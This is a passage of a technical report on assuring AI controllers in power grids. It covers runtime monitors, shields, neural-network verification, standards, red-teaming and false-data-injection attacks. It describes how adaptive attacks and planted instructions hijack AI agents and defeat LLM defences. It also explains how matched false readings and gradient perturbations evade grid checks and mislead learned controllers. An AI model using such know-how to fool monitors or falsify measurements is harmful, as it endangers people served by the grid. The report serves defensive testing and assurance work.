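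Suppose an AI controller adjusts the feeder's solar output every minute, and the voltage limit is 1.05. The AI and changes in demand can together raise the voltage by at most 0.005 per minute. The safe controller can only cut solar output in fixed steps, and its first cut takes a minute to have an effect. If the monitor leaves the AI in control now and switches to the safe controller at the next check, a minute later, the voltage can rise for two minutes before the cut takes effect. The monitor therefore needs a margin of 2 × 0.005 = 0.010, so the AI may stay in control only while the voltage is at or below 1.040.

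1. At 14:00 the voltage is 1.032. The worst case is 1.042, so the AI stays in control.
2. At 14:01 the voltage is 1.037. The worst case is 1.047, and the AI still stays.
3. At 14:02 the voltage is 1.042. The worst case is now 1.052, so the monitor hands control to the safe controller.
4. During the minute before the first cut takes effect, the voltage may climb to 1.047, which is still below the limit.
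5. The safe controller keeps cutting until the voltage is down to, say, 1.030. The monitor then lets the AI back in. The gap between 1.030 and 1.040 stops control from flipping back and forth.

The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover from the worst order the AI could give, so it never has to judge whether the AI is sensible, faulty or under an attacker's influence. The proof therefore concerns the safe controller, the monitor and the physical limits on how fast voltage can change, all of which are much simpler than a neural network.

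The reserve reduces performance. If the safe controller needed three minutes to take effect instead of one, the reserve would double to 0.020 and the AI would lose control at 1.030. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, make the general point that the AI can operate only within the region from which the safe controller is certified to recover. They widen that region by switching between several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, but they tested it on mobile robots, which have far fewer changing quantities than a grid.

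The draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls the attraction of this design "separation". The safety argument is based on the monitor, so the owner can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the argument. For a model updated every few months, this could decide whether certification is practical. The paper also warns that a common way of certifying these systems breaks the separation, so owners can't assume they have it just because the system includes a monitor.

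The backup has to work differently from the AI, so running a second copy and comparing the answers would not be enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies share design faults, which are common in learned components. *GURU* reports that the main worry with digital controls in nuclear plants is likewise a software fault present in every identical copy.

### Shields for learning controllers

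Shields, which researchers developed largely for reinforcement learning, do a similar job one action at a time. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), they monitor or correct unsafe actions to enforce temporal-logic constraints, which state exactly what must always hold or in what order things must happen.

For example, suppose a water tower must never run empty. In each period customers draw 1 or 2 units, and the pump adds 2 units if it is on. With 1 or 2 units in the tower, leaving the pump off could empty it, so the shield forces the pump on. With 3 or more units, the learning controller can turn the pump on or off, because even a draw of 2 units leaves at least 1, and the pump can then keep the level from falling further.

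The designer finds these rules by working backwards. The designer marks "empty" as forbidden, then marks every level from which no choice is certain to avoid a forbidden level, and repeats this step until no new levels are marked. If the pump could add only 1 unit per period, the marks would spread from level 1 to level 2 and on up to the top of the tower. Neither a shield nor any amount of training could then guarantee supply against constant heavy demand, because the pump would be too small, and it is useful to learn this before anyone buys the AI.

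Shields also address a weakness of the training methods tested in RL2Grid, the grid-control benchmark described earlier, which struggled with limits that apply at every moment. A shield enforces such a limit from outside the training. Large networks are difficult to shield because they have so many possible states. Ten towers with ten levels each have ten billion combined states, and a power grid's voltages and flows vary continuously, so a designer has to simplify the network first and may omit something dangerous.

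### Proving a limit on a neural network

Monitors and shields treat the AI as a black box. Neural-network verification analyzes the network itself to determine whether any input in a given range can produce an output beyond a given limit. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the inputs, a proof covers all of them, including any that an attacker might pick from that range.

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. Its input x says how far a voltage reading is from its target, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its output is the size of the adjustment the network orders, and the adjustment must never exceed 1.5. The network has two neurons, each of which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero:

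h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output = h₁ + h₂

The quickest method tracks a separate range for each neuron. Each can produce anything from 0 to 1, so by this method their sum could be as high as 2, and the method can't determine whether it ever exceeds 1.5. The method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being at 1.

A better method keeps x in the formula by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the first neuron never rises above (x + 1)/2 and the second never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

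(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The output can never exceed 1, so the limit of 1.5 holds for every reading in the range. Splitting the range at zero would also have worked, because one neuron is always off on each half and even the quick method then gives a maximum of 1.

Real verifiers combine these steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading tool that first attacks the network, following the slope of the output to search for an input that breaks the limit. If the attack fails, the tool computes straight-line bounds through all the layers. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input range into smaller boxes and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. The result is one of three: verified, falsified with a concrete counterexample, or unknown because time ran out.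 After an unknown result, the operator still doesn't know whether the network is safe.

### What proofs have achieved on power grids

Researchers have had most success verifying networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) started with a related task, judging whether an operating point is secure. It used a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons and a test grid with 9 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed worst-case violations for grids of up to 300 buses and found that they could be about ten times as bad as the worst found by ordinary sampling. They encoded the networks exactly, so much of that gap probably reflects bad inputs that the samples missed.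 The worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, which is a good reason to train on a wider range than the network will meet in use.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the full alternating-current equations on power systems with up to 793 buses. One of their two neural network designs predicts the voltage at every bus and runs at least 6,780 times faster than a conventional solver. They trained each network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an added penalty for the worst violation that the verifier couldn't rule out. They then compared the worst violation in 5,000 test cases with the proven upper bound over the whole input range, in which each load varied between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The table shows how far voltage could go beyond its limits, in per unit, for the design that predicts voltages.

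| Grid | Neurons in each of 3 layers | Worst in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The penalty helps considerably, but the ceilings are still too high to use. On the feeder, even 0.01 beyond the limit was unsafe. A ceiling of 0.35 means only that the verifier couldn't rule out a violation of that size. Giraud and colleagues attribute the loose ceilings to short time limits and the nonlinear equations. So for the 57-bus grid, nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.00 and 0.13 comes from rare bad inputs and how much from looseness in the proof.

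On the 57-bus grid, the proof ruled out every line overload. The other design predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a power-flow solver. On the 118-bus grid, the proven upper bound on its generator voltage violations was 0.00. But the verifier can't analyse the solver, so this design has no proof about line flows. Quantities the proof doesn't cover can get worse, as on the 300-bus grid, where the design's worst line-flow violation in testing rose from 1.20 to 1.77 after the extra training.

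The largest of these neural networks has only 750 hidden neurons, while language models have billions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible, and recommends a simplex arrangement to cover what the proofs do not.

### What the standards offer

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It defines properties to check, including stability (whether the output stays steady when the input varies), sensitivity (how strongly the output responds) and reachability (whether the system can end up in a particular state). In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) object that the standard mainly suits classifiers and similar models and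 sets no performance measures for these properties.

They supply measures for a reinforcement-learning agent that relieves overloaded power lines. They measure stability by counting how often disturbed inputs change the agent's decision, and reachability by counting how many steps the simulated grid survives. These measures are sensible, but they come from runs against simulated faults and attacks. When the AI is a grid controller, then, the properties that the standard describes in the language of proof are only tested.

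Work on AI in functional safety is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Supporters of independent protection prefer the second arrangement. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to go further, and ISO/IEC lists its first part under the title "Requirements". According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will also consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

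### What governments advise on language models

The joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 supports this view for language models. It warns, under reliability in a table of risks, that they "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, because AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone and a language model can invent plausible but false information and mislead the people who rely on it. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety. Their wording is "AI such as LLMs", so it is unclear whether the warning extends to a small neural network with a proven output limit.

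The agencies' remedies resemble a simplex architecture run by an organisation. They advise owners to set thresholds at which a process falls back to non-AI systems, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Before adopting AI, owners should consider whether an established technology would do the job. CISA also insists that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set failure rates or require proofs. It also recommends red-teaming, so the agencies evidently see protection and attack testing as compatible.

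Developers of AI agents have been slow to adopt these methods. Al-Refai and colleagues found little integration of formal verification or runtime monitoring in any of the four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems.

### Where the guarantees stop

A proof covers one version of one model over one range of inputs. Giraud and colleagues' results apply to loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, so they don't cover a night when demand falls to 50%. An owner who retrains the network has to run the verifier again. The range can also be too wide for a useful result. Narrowing it shrank the proven violations, but for the design that predicts generator settings, they came close to zero only when the range was nearly a single level of demand.

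A proof about the output also takes the input as given. With the feeder's false voltage reading, the network can stay within its proven limit and still approve the unsafe release. Simplex monitors and shields have the same weakness. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that both assume the monitor receives the true state, and shows that a physics-based gate for AI agents can approve unsafe requests when its measurements are false.

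Shared inputs also make a backup less protective than the individual failure rates suggest. If the AI and its backup each fail 1% of the time, independently, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, they fail together about once in 1,000. An attacker who controls a sensor that both use can make them fail together every time. CISA lists this as a cybersecurity risk, warning that manipulation of AI data, models or software could bypass functional safety measures. The once-in-57-years figure for the gas station holds only if the trip has its own sensor that the attacker can't reach.

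Protection also covers only the hazards someone anticipated. A high-pressure trip does nothing when an AI system stops a water pump and the pressure falls too low. CISA says that adding AI to an existing network inevitably creates new failure states, which operators must then add to their safety procedures. Operators can do that only for the states they have recognised.

In many process plants, the safe response to trouble is to shut down. A utility often can't shut down safely, because disconnecting a power line can overload nearby lines and closing a gas valve in winter leaves homes without heat. An attacker who can't push the voltage past its limit may still do harm by pushing it just far enough to trigger the protection, and may be able to repeat this the next day.

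## The case for attacking the whole system

A relief valve protects a boiler only if nobody has wedged it shut, and a pressure trip protects a gas network only if its sensor reads correctly. Supporters of red-teaming argue that an attacker will target assumptions like these rather than the part of the system that has been proven to work. They say the only way to learn how a system fails is to have capable people attack all of it, including the model, its data feeds, the safety gate, the staff and the procedures they follow.

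### Why random tests miss the worst case

Reliability tests sample ordinary conditions, so they can miss the worst-case conditions an attacker would search for. Suppose the AI check on solar releases approves an unsafe request only when one input falls within a band covering a millionth of its range. Random tests would need about 690,000 tries for an even chance of hitting the band. But if the check gives a confidence score that shows which half of the remaining range contains the band, a tester can discard the other half after each try. Twenty tries are then enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real searches are rarely this tidy, but an attacker who gets feedback can find a failure in an afternoon that random testing would almost certainly miss.

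No number of failed attacks can prove a system safe, as engineers who prefer proofs point out, and the problem is especially bad for language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations relying on models in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond adversarial testing. They still consider the testing useful, because it can close off many routes and make an attack too difficult for most attackers.

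A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one, because a single unsafe approval disproves the claim that the check blocks every unsafe release. The record of the attack also shows which assumption was false.

### How fixed attacks flatter a defence

Developers often test a defence by replaying a stored set of known attacks. An adaptive attack is harder to withstand. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, describes it as an attack built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the testers have to attack the new version.

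Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an AI agent on simulated office tasks in which some of the material contained planted instructions. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so testing with existing attacks alone would have greatly understated the agent's vulnerability. The model dates from October 2024, so neither figure describes current agents.

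In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reported that an automated adaptive attack on a chatbot succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, and 97.9% and 93.4% with two fixed defences.

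All of these experiments used chatbots or office agents, which accept almost any text. A check that reads a few voltages gives an attacker far fewer inputs to manipulate, so its failure rate could be far lower. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A utility also needs to know how much effort that would take.

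The measured unsafe-approval rate also depends on how testers count successes. Suppose they try three attack methods on the same 100 unsafe requests, and each method gets 20 approved. If they report the best single method, the rate is 20%. But if the methods succeed on different requests, an attacker who can choose the right method for each one gets 60 approved. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends the stricter count, which includes every request that at least one method gets approved.

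Good adaptive testing takes skill, and skilled testers are scarce. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. They concluded that such attacks could not be automated, because each one must be carefully tuned to the defence. Automation has improved since then, but Nasr and colleagues still call human testers the most effective, though expensive, source of tailored attacks. A utility must also find testers who understand both machine learning and its network.

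Reusing attacks helps with the shortage of specialists. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A utility could therefore start with attacks that have worked on robust models and save its expensive specialists for the systems those attacks don't break.

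### Failures between sound parts

Suppose the feeder's voltage is at 1.036, its limit is 1.05, and the reading refreshes once a minute. One AI agent manages the solar farm and another manages a battery. Within the same minute, each asks to feed in more power, which would raise the voltage by 0.008. The automatic check adds 0.008 to the latest reading, gets 1.044, and approves the first request. It does the same for the second. The voltage then rises to

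1.036 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 1.052,

which is above the limit.

The sensor was accurate, both agents followed their instructions, and the check calculated correctly each time, so separate tests of the four parts could all have found no faults. An attacker who can influence when the agents act, perhaps through a planted message, can cause this failure without falsifying any measurements.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe several ways agents can fail together even though each one works alone. Their outputs can be valid separately but contradict each other when combined, as on the feeder. An error can also pass from agent to agent and gain authority each time one repeats it. These examples come from military planning, but a utility that links a forecasting agent to a switching agent creates the same kind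 of connection. Zografopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that assessing only the physical, operational or digital side of the grid misses the damage when several of these fail together.

Testing the whole system can also show that it is safer than its parts. Suppose each attempt to fool the AI check has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with 100 attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose the control room notices one failed attempt in ten and shuts the attacker out. On each attempt, the chance of success is 0.01 and the chance of being caught is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds before being caught with probability

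0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%.

A test of the check alone would have missed the protection that the staff provide.

### What a threat model has to state

A red team can't try everything, so its threat model has to set limits in advance on the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget.

The red team's goal should be a physical harm, such as pushing the feeder's voltage above 1.05 per unit. Vassilev and colleagues instead sort attackers' goals by their effect on the AI system. An attacker may make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information from it. With generative models, an attacker may also get around the owner's restrictions on use. These categories are useful for finding attacks but don't measure the danger to the public. A wrong result could waste a little solar power or overload a line, and both would fall in the same category.

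Access means what the attacker can alter. The routes that matter most in these networks fit fairly well into NIST's categories.

| Route | What the attacker can alter | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feed | Readings that the model receives in use | Testing data control |
| Vendor's cloud | The model or its code | Model control or source code control |
| Document | Text that a language model will read | Resource control |
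| Training data | Examples from which the model learns | Training data control |
| Insider | Whatever the person's job allows | No single term |

NIST also lists query access, the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An attacker may not need to break into a utility to get it if the vendor sells the same product to anyone.

An attacker's knowledge of the system's internals can range from little or none (black-box) to complete (white-box). Black-box tests resemble what most outsiders can do, while white-box tests show the worst case and often save time, because testers don't have to spend weeks working out what a former employee would already know. A utility that can afford only one is probably better off with the white-box test, since it may keep the equipment for twenty years and can't count on its designs staying secret that long.

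The budget covers time, money, computing power and the number of attempts. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have failed for lasting reasons. Testers can't tell those failures from bad luck after a single attempt.

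*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete threat model for a simulated nuclear control room run by five language-model agents. The attacker tries to make the plant lose any one of six critical safety functions. The attacker can send up to ten messages per session, as an outsider, as someone posing as an insider, through a compromised supplier, or through a compromised AI assistant. After each message the attacker normally sees a short, partly redacted summary of its effects, though a white-box version reveals the full change in the plant's state. The threat model excludes physical access, genuine operator credentials and direct use of the control console, so even a perfect score would provide no evidence about those routes.

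### Component tests, system tests and exercises with staff

A component test attacks one part on its own, such as the AI check or the filter for bad readings. It costs little, testers can repeat it thousands of times, and a failure shows which part is faulty.

A system test attacks the complete chain on a simulated network and counts only unsafe commands that get through. NRT-Bench works this way, except that a rule-based program stands in for the human who approves important actions. Its published attacks are also fixed, and Lee and colleagues caution that replaying them does not measure the worst an adaptive attacker could do to each model.

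An exercise with staff puts real operators in front of a simulator, with their usual procedures, alarms and workload, and measures how often and how quickly they catch the attack. Richard and colleagues say that judging human supervision requires methods from research on human subjects, and they leave human supervision out of their own assessment. A system test in which a program clicks "approve" can't support a utility's claim that its operators will catch a bad recommendation.

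Component tests are still useful to a team that attacks the whole system, because system tests are slow and their results are noisy. If the team makes 100 attacks before a repair and 100 after it, a drop from 6 unsafe approvals to 4 could easily be due to chance. Thousands of component tests can show whether the repaired part has improved, and a smaller number of system tests can then show whether that makes the whole system safer.

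AI agents make all of these tests harder to interpret. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers usually assume that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, and that a result stays valid until somebody changes the software. But an agent chooses some of its own sources, and its memory can change its behaviour without a software update. This is a serious objection to red-teaming, because an agent that passes a test in March may behave differently in June.

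Richard and colleagues respond by making narrower claims. Testers can specify one role and set of operating conditions, measure how much results vary between runs, and enforce some constraints while the agent is working. The owner can then set conditions under which the evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a grid agent, the claim might cover only proposals for switching on ten named feeders, and expire after three months or when the agent gets a new tool. A red team can test this claim because it is much narrower than "the agent is safe".

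### What banks already do

European financial regulators already require some firms to undergo simulated attacks on the whole organisation. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for red-teaming based on intelligence about real attackers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms that the authorities select to run similar tests, normally at least every three years.

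A test goes roughly as follows:

1. A small control team inside the bank agrees with the authority which critical functions to test. The bank's defenders don't know about the test.
2. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how, and the testers turn this into attack scenarios.
3. The red team attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access that a real attacker might have gained with more time.
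4. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together afterwards. The bank then plans its repairs, and the authority confirms that the test met the requirements.

DORA also addresses the shortage of testers by letting many firms use their own staff if the authority agrees, but these firms must bring in outside testers for every third test. The most significant banks must always use outside testers.

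Much of this would work for a utility. Testers could attack people and procedures as well as software, and a leg-up would let them study a corrupted sensor without first spending months gaining access to it. Testing on live systems is harder to carry over, because an attack on a utility network could injure someone, whereas a bank can often reverse a false payment. Utility testers should therefore stop short of the real equipment and finish the attack on a simulator or test bench. The threat model would also have to name the AI as a target, because a conventional red team might steal a password and never attack the model. DORA shows that regulators can organise such tests across an industry, but not that the tests prevent attacks.

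The last objection is that findings can help attackers, which is a real danger where many utilities run the same product and take months to update it. CAISI and its partners analysed the attacks from the contest on 13 models and found that some families of attack often worked across models, so publishing an attack on one vendor's agent could expose another's. Under DORA, firms send the authority a summary of the findings and their repair plans, and don't have to publish them. For their simulated plant, Lee and colleagues released the attack messages so that others could repeat the tests, but withheld the program that generated them.

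Keeping everything secret is also risky, because other owners of the product will remain exposed to a weakness they don't know about. A sensible compromise is to give the vendor the full details, tell the other owners what kind of weakness it is and how to fix it, and keep the working attack private.

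## Whether false measurements can produce unsafe commands

False measurements can undermine even a proven safety component. They are dangerous if they pass the checks that utilities already run on their data and then lead to an unsafe command. Researchers showed in 2009 how false readings can pass these checks. There is less evidence that they then lead to unsafe commands, because many experiments stop once the model has given a wrong answer.

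### How false readings pass the usual check

A power grid has more meters than state estimation strictly needs, so a single false reading usually contradicts the others. In simplified linear form, engineers describe the relationship as

z = Hx + e.

z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any condition. H depends on how the lines connect and their electrical properties.

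The software calculates x̂, the estimate that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold, the software flags a possible bad reading.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can defeat this check. The attacker picks any error c to put into the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. Because Hc fits the equation perfectly, the best estimate moves to x̂ + c. The new residual is

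(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as the old one. If the honest readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too. The check detects disagreement between meters, and these readings all agree on a condition that doesn't exist.

The junction from the start of the report has two unknowns, the flows on its two outgoing lines, and three meters, which measure line 1, line 2 and the total flowing in. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). As before, the meters read 60, 46 and 100, and the estimated values are 58, 44 and 102. The residual is (2, 2, −2), whose length is about 3.5. The threshold in this example is 5.

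Suppose an attacker wants line 1 to look 20 units less loaded than it is. Then c is (−20, 0), and Hc is (−20, 0, −20), so the attacker has to change two meters.

| Readings | Line 1 | Line 2 | Inflow | Estimate for line 1 | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 46 | 100 | 58 | 3.5 |
| Only the line 1 meter altered | 40 | 46 | 100 | 44.7 | 8.1 |
| Line 1 and inflow meters altered together | 40 | 46 | 80 | 38 | 3.5 |

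The software detects false measurements that are inconsistent with each other but accepts those altered to match. If line 1 can safely carry 65 units, it now appears to have 27 units to spare when it has only 7. An operator or AI controller that moves another 20 units onto it will load it to 78, which is 13 above the limit.

Guarding only the inflow meter doesn't help, because the attacker can lower the line 1 reading by 20 and raise the line 2 reading by 20, which leaves the total unchanged. Guarding any two of the three meters rules out a perfectly matched attack, but an attacker who controls only the line 1 meter could still lower its reading to 46 and stay under the threshold. The residual would be 4.6 and the estimate would be 48.7, more than 9 units too low.

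The attacker needs more meters on larger grids, but not very many. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids of 9 to 300 buses. The largest had 1,122 meters, and the attacker usually needed 10 of them to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown.

The attacker also has to know the current H. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that this is hard. A grid's layout changes often, through maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something wrong. The linear equation is also an approximation that gets less accurate on large grids, so the real effect there may be smaller.

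Later work removed some of these obstacles. *A Case Study on Implementing False Data Injection Attacks* carries out the attack end to end against the full nonlinear equations by altering the software in remote terminal units. One unit can forward readings from several meters, so an attacker may not have to tamper with each meter separately.

An attacker does not need this mathematics when a decision depends on one sensor that no other meter can check, as with the feeder's false voltage reading.

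### How small changes mislead a learned model

Learned models have a second weakness, which is that small input errors chosen by an attacker can change the output far more than random errors of the same size. Suppose a model adds up 100 readings, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If every reading has a random error of 0.01, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.1. An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the total by 1.0, ten times as much, even though no single reading looks wrong.

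A neural network isn't a simple sum, but close to any particular input it behaves roughly like one. The slope of its output with respect to each reading (the gradient) takes the place of the weight. The quickest attack changes every reading by the maximum amount δ in the direction the slope indicates:

s_adv = s + δ · sign(gradient).

A stronger version takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slope after each one, and never moves a reading more than δ from its true value. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate the slope directly. Without that access, the attacker can estimate it by nudging each reading up and down and recording how the output changes, but needs a copy of the model to experiment on.

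These attacks came from image recognition. Unlike pixels, grid readings have to obey Kirchhoff's laws and be consistent with H, and Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the two cases. Against an image classifier, the quick attack soon succeeded with barely visible changes. Against a learned detector of false grid data, its success rate stayed low while the residual kept growing, so the ordinary residual check would have caught the attack before it became useful.

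Attackers can start from a matched attack of the 2009 kind and add a further change that also fools the learned detector. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that this works, but that attacks that evade the detector more reliably tend to produce errors further from the one the attacker wanted. Tests will therefore overstate the danger if they leave out the residual check, and understate it if they only use attacks borrowed from image recognition.

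Zografopoulos and colleagues favour defences that keep changing. The operator can slightly alter the electrical properties of some lines, which changes H, so an attack built on the old H no longer matches the new one. The operator can also switch between several detectors or combine their results by vote. Altering the lines adds to operating costs, and it protects the system only until the attacker learns the new H.

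An attacker can also poison the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes on true readings. This requires no access to the network while the model is in use, and checking live data won't reveal the problem. Models that keep retraining on recent measurements are especially exposed, since an attacker can feed them slightly false data for months.

### Forecasts and stability judgements

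A false forecast causes physical damage only if someone acts on it, and the direction of the error matters more than its average size. Zografopoulos and colleagues, discussing electricity prices, point out that underestimating a shortage can leave a grid without enough reserves, whereas overestimating ordinary prices mostly wastes money. An attacker would push the forecast in the more dangerous direction, which a test that reports only the average error would miss.

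One recommendation is to use models that forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities. If new data falls far outside the range, the system can switch to another model or call an operator. This should catch crude falsification, though an attacker can still move the forecast within the range.

The evidence on stability judgements has a similar limit. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, described earlier for its proofs, also used its methods to look for inputs that make a network misjudge whether an operating point is secure. Such an error makes the grid unsafe only if operators then run it at that point.

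### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Experiments with reinforcement-learning controllers can go further, because the simulator calculates how the controller's actions affect the grid. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a controller that sets solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators once an hour on a standard 123-bus distribution grid. Their attacker had full knowledge of the controller's internals and could change the voltage readings by up to 0.1, presumably per unit. The attack steered the controller towards the action that the controller itself rated worst.

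Over 50 simulated days, Chung and Zhang counted a violation each time a bus voltage was more than 5% from its nominal value. They counted 650 violations with true readings, 3,000 under the quick attack, and 5,437 under the stronger attack, or about 4.5 per hourly step.

The buses were actually outside their limits in the simulation, so the controller's commands were unsafe. But the experiment favored the attacker. A change of 0.1 is as wide as the whole safe band from 0.95 to 1.05, so a line at its upper limit could appear to be at its lower one. The false readings also didn't have to be consistent with one another, and a residual check might have flagged them. Even without an attack, the controller broke the limits 650 times, so it isn't ready for a real grid.

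The quick attack lowered the controller's average reward more than the stronger attack did (to −23.3, against −20.0), but it caused far fewer voltage violations. The reward combines voltage with power losses and equipment wear. A red team that ranked attacks by reward would have reported the less dangerous one as the worst.

Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on falsified readings, a defence called adversarial training. The table gives the number of violations under each attack.

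| Training | Quick attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| True readings only | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Includes the quick attack | 0 | 257 |
| Includes the stronger attack | 0 | 0 |

This is an impressive improvement, and the hardened controllers also earned slightly better rewards on true readings than the original. However, the two attacks are similar in that both follow the gradient of the controller's output. The zeros in the last row don't apply to an attacker who cuts off a reading or replaces it with meaningless values.

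Tjhay and colleagues, whose measures of stability and survival appeared earlier, tried that kind of attacker too. Their 2025 experiment used an AI agent that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid, over 35 runs of up to four weeks. They fed the agent false readings from three sources while leaving the grid itself untouched:

- A random source imitated faults, with missing or wrong readings that lasted half an hour on average.
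- A gradient-based attacker changed readings by up to 10% at every step.
- A learned attacker practised against the agent and chose when to strike. It could make changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

The agent coped well with the first two. When a new random fault appeared in 20% of steps, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did with true readings. The gradient-based attacker changed fewer than 2 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, and the grid still survived more than 90% as long as normal. The learned attacker changed about 53 actions per 1,000 steps and cut the grid's survival time to less than 30% of normal.

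So a utility that tested this agent with random faults, or even with a standard gradient attack, would have concluded that it was robust. But the learned attacker's advantage can't be attributed to timing alone, because it was also the only deliberate attacker that could insert zeros and huge values. A simple range check would probably have blocked some of them. Tjhay and colleagues chose the 10% limit because an earlier study had found that state estimation couldn't detect changes below it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a reading of zero.

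They also measured resilience, meaning how far the agent's performance falls after false readings begin and how quickly it recovers. They recorded the time from the start of a drop in reward to its lowest point, the time from there to the best recovery, and the area between the reward curves with and without false readings. On average, the reward took 35 to 40 hours of simulated time to reach its lowest point and 33 to 44 hours to recover, depending on the source.

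Counting drops in reward can understate an attack's severity, because a collapsed grid produces no further drops. The learned attacker caused the fewest drops per 1,000 steps, although it brought the grid down soonest. Comparing the grid's physical state with its undisturbed state was more revealing. By that measure, recovery from the learned attacker took about 88 hours, against 38 for the gradient-based one. A safety component should therefore be judged first on whether the grid survives and then on its resilience.

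Tjhay and colleagues leave pass marks for all of these measures to future work, so providers would still have to choose their own for the AI Act.

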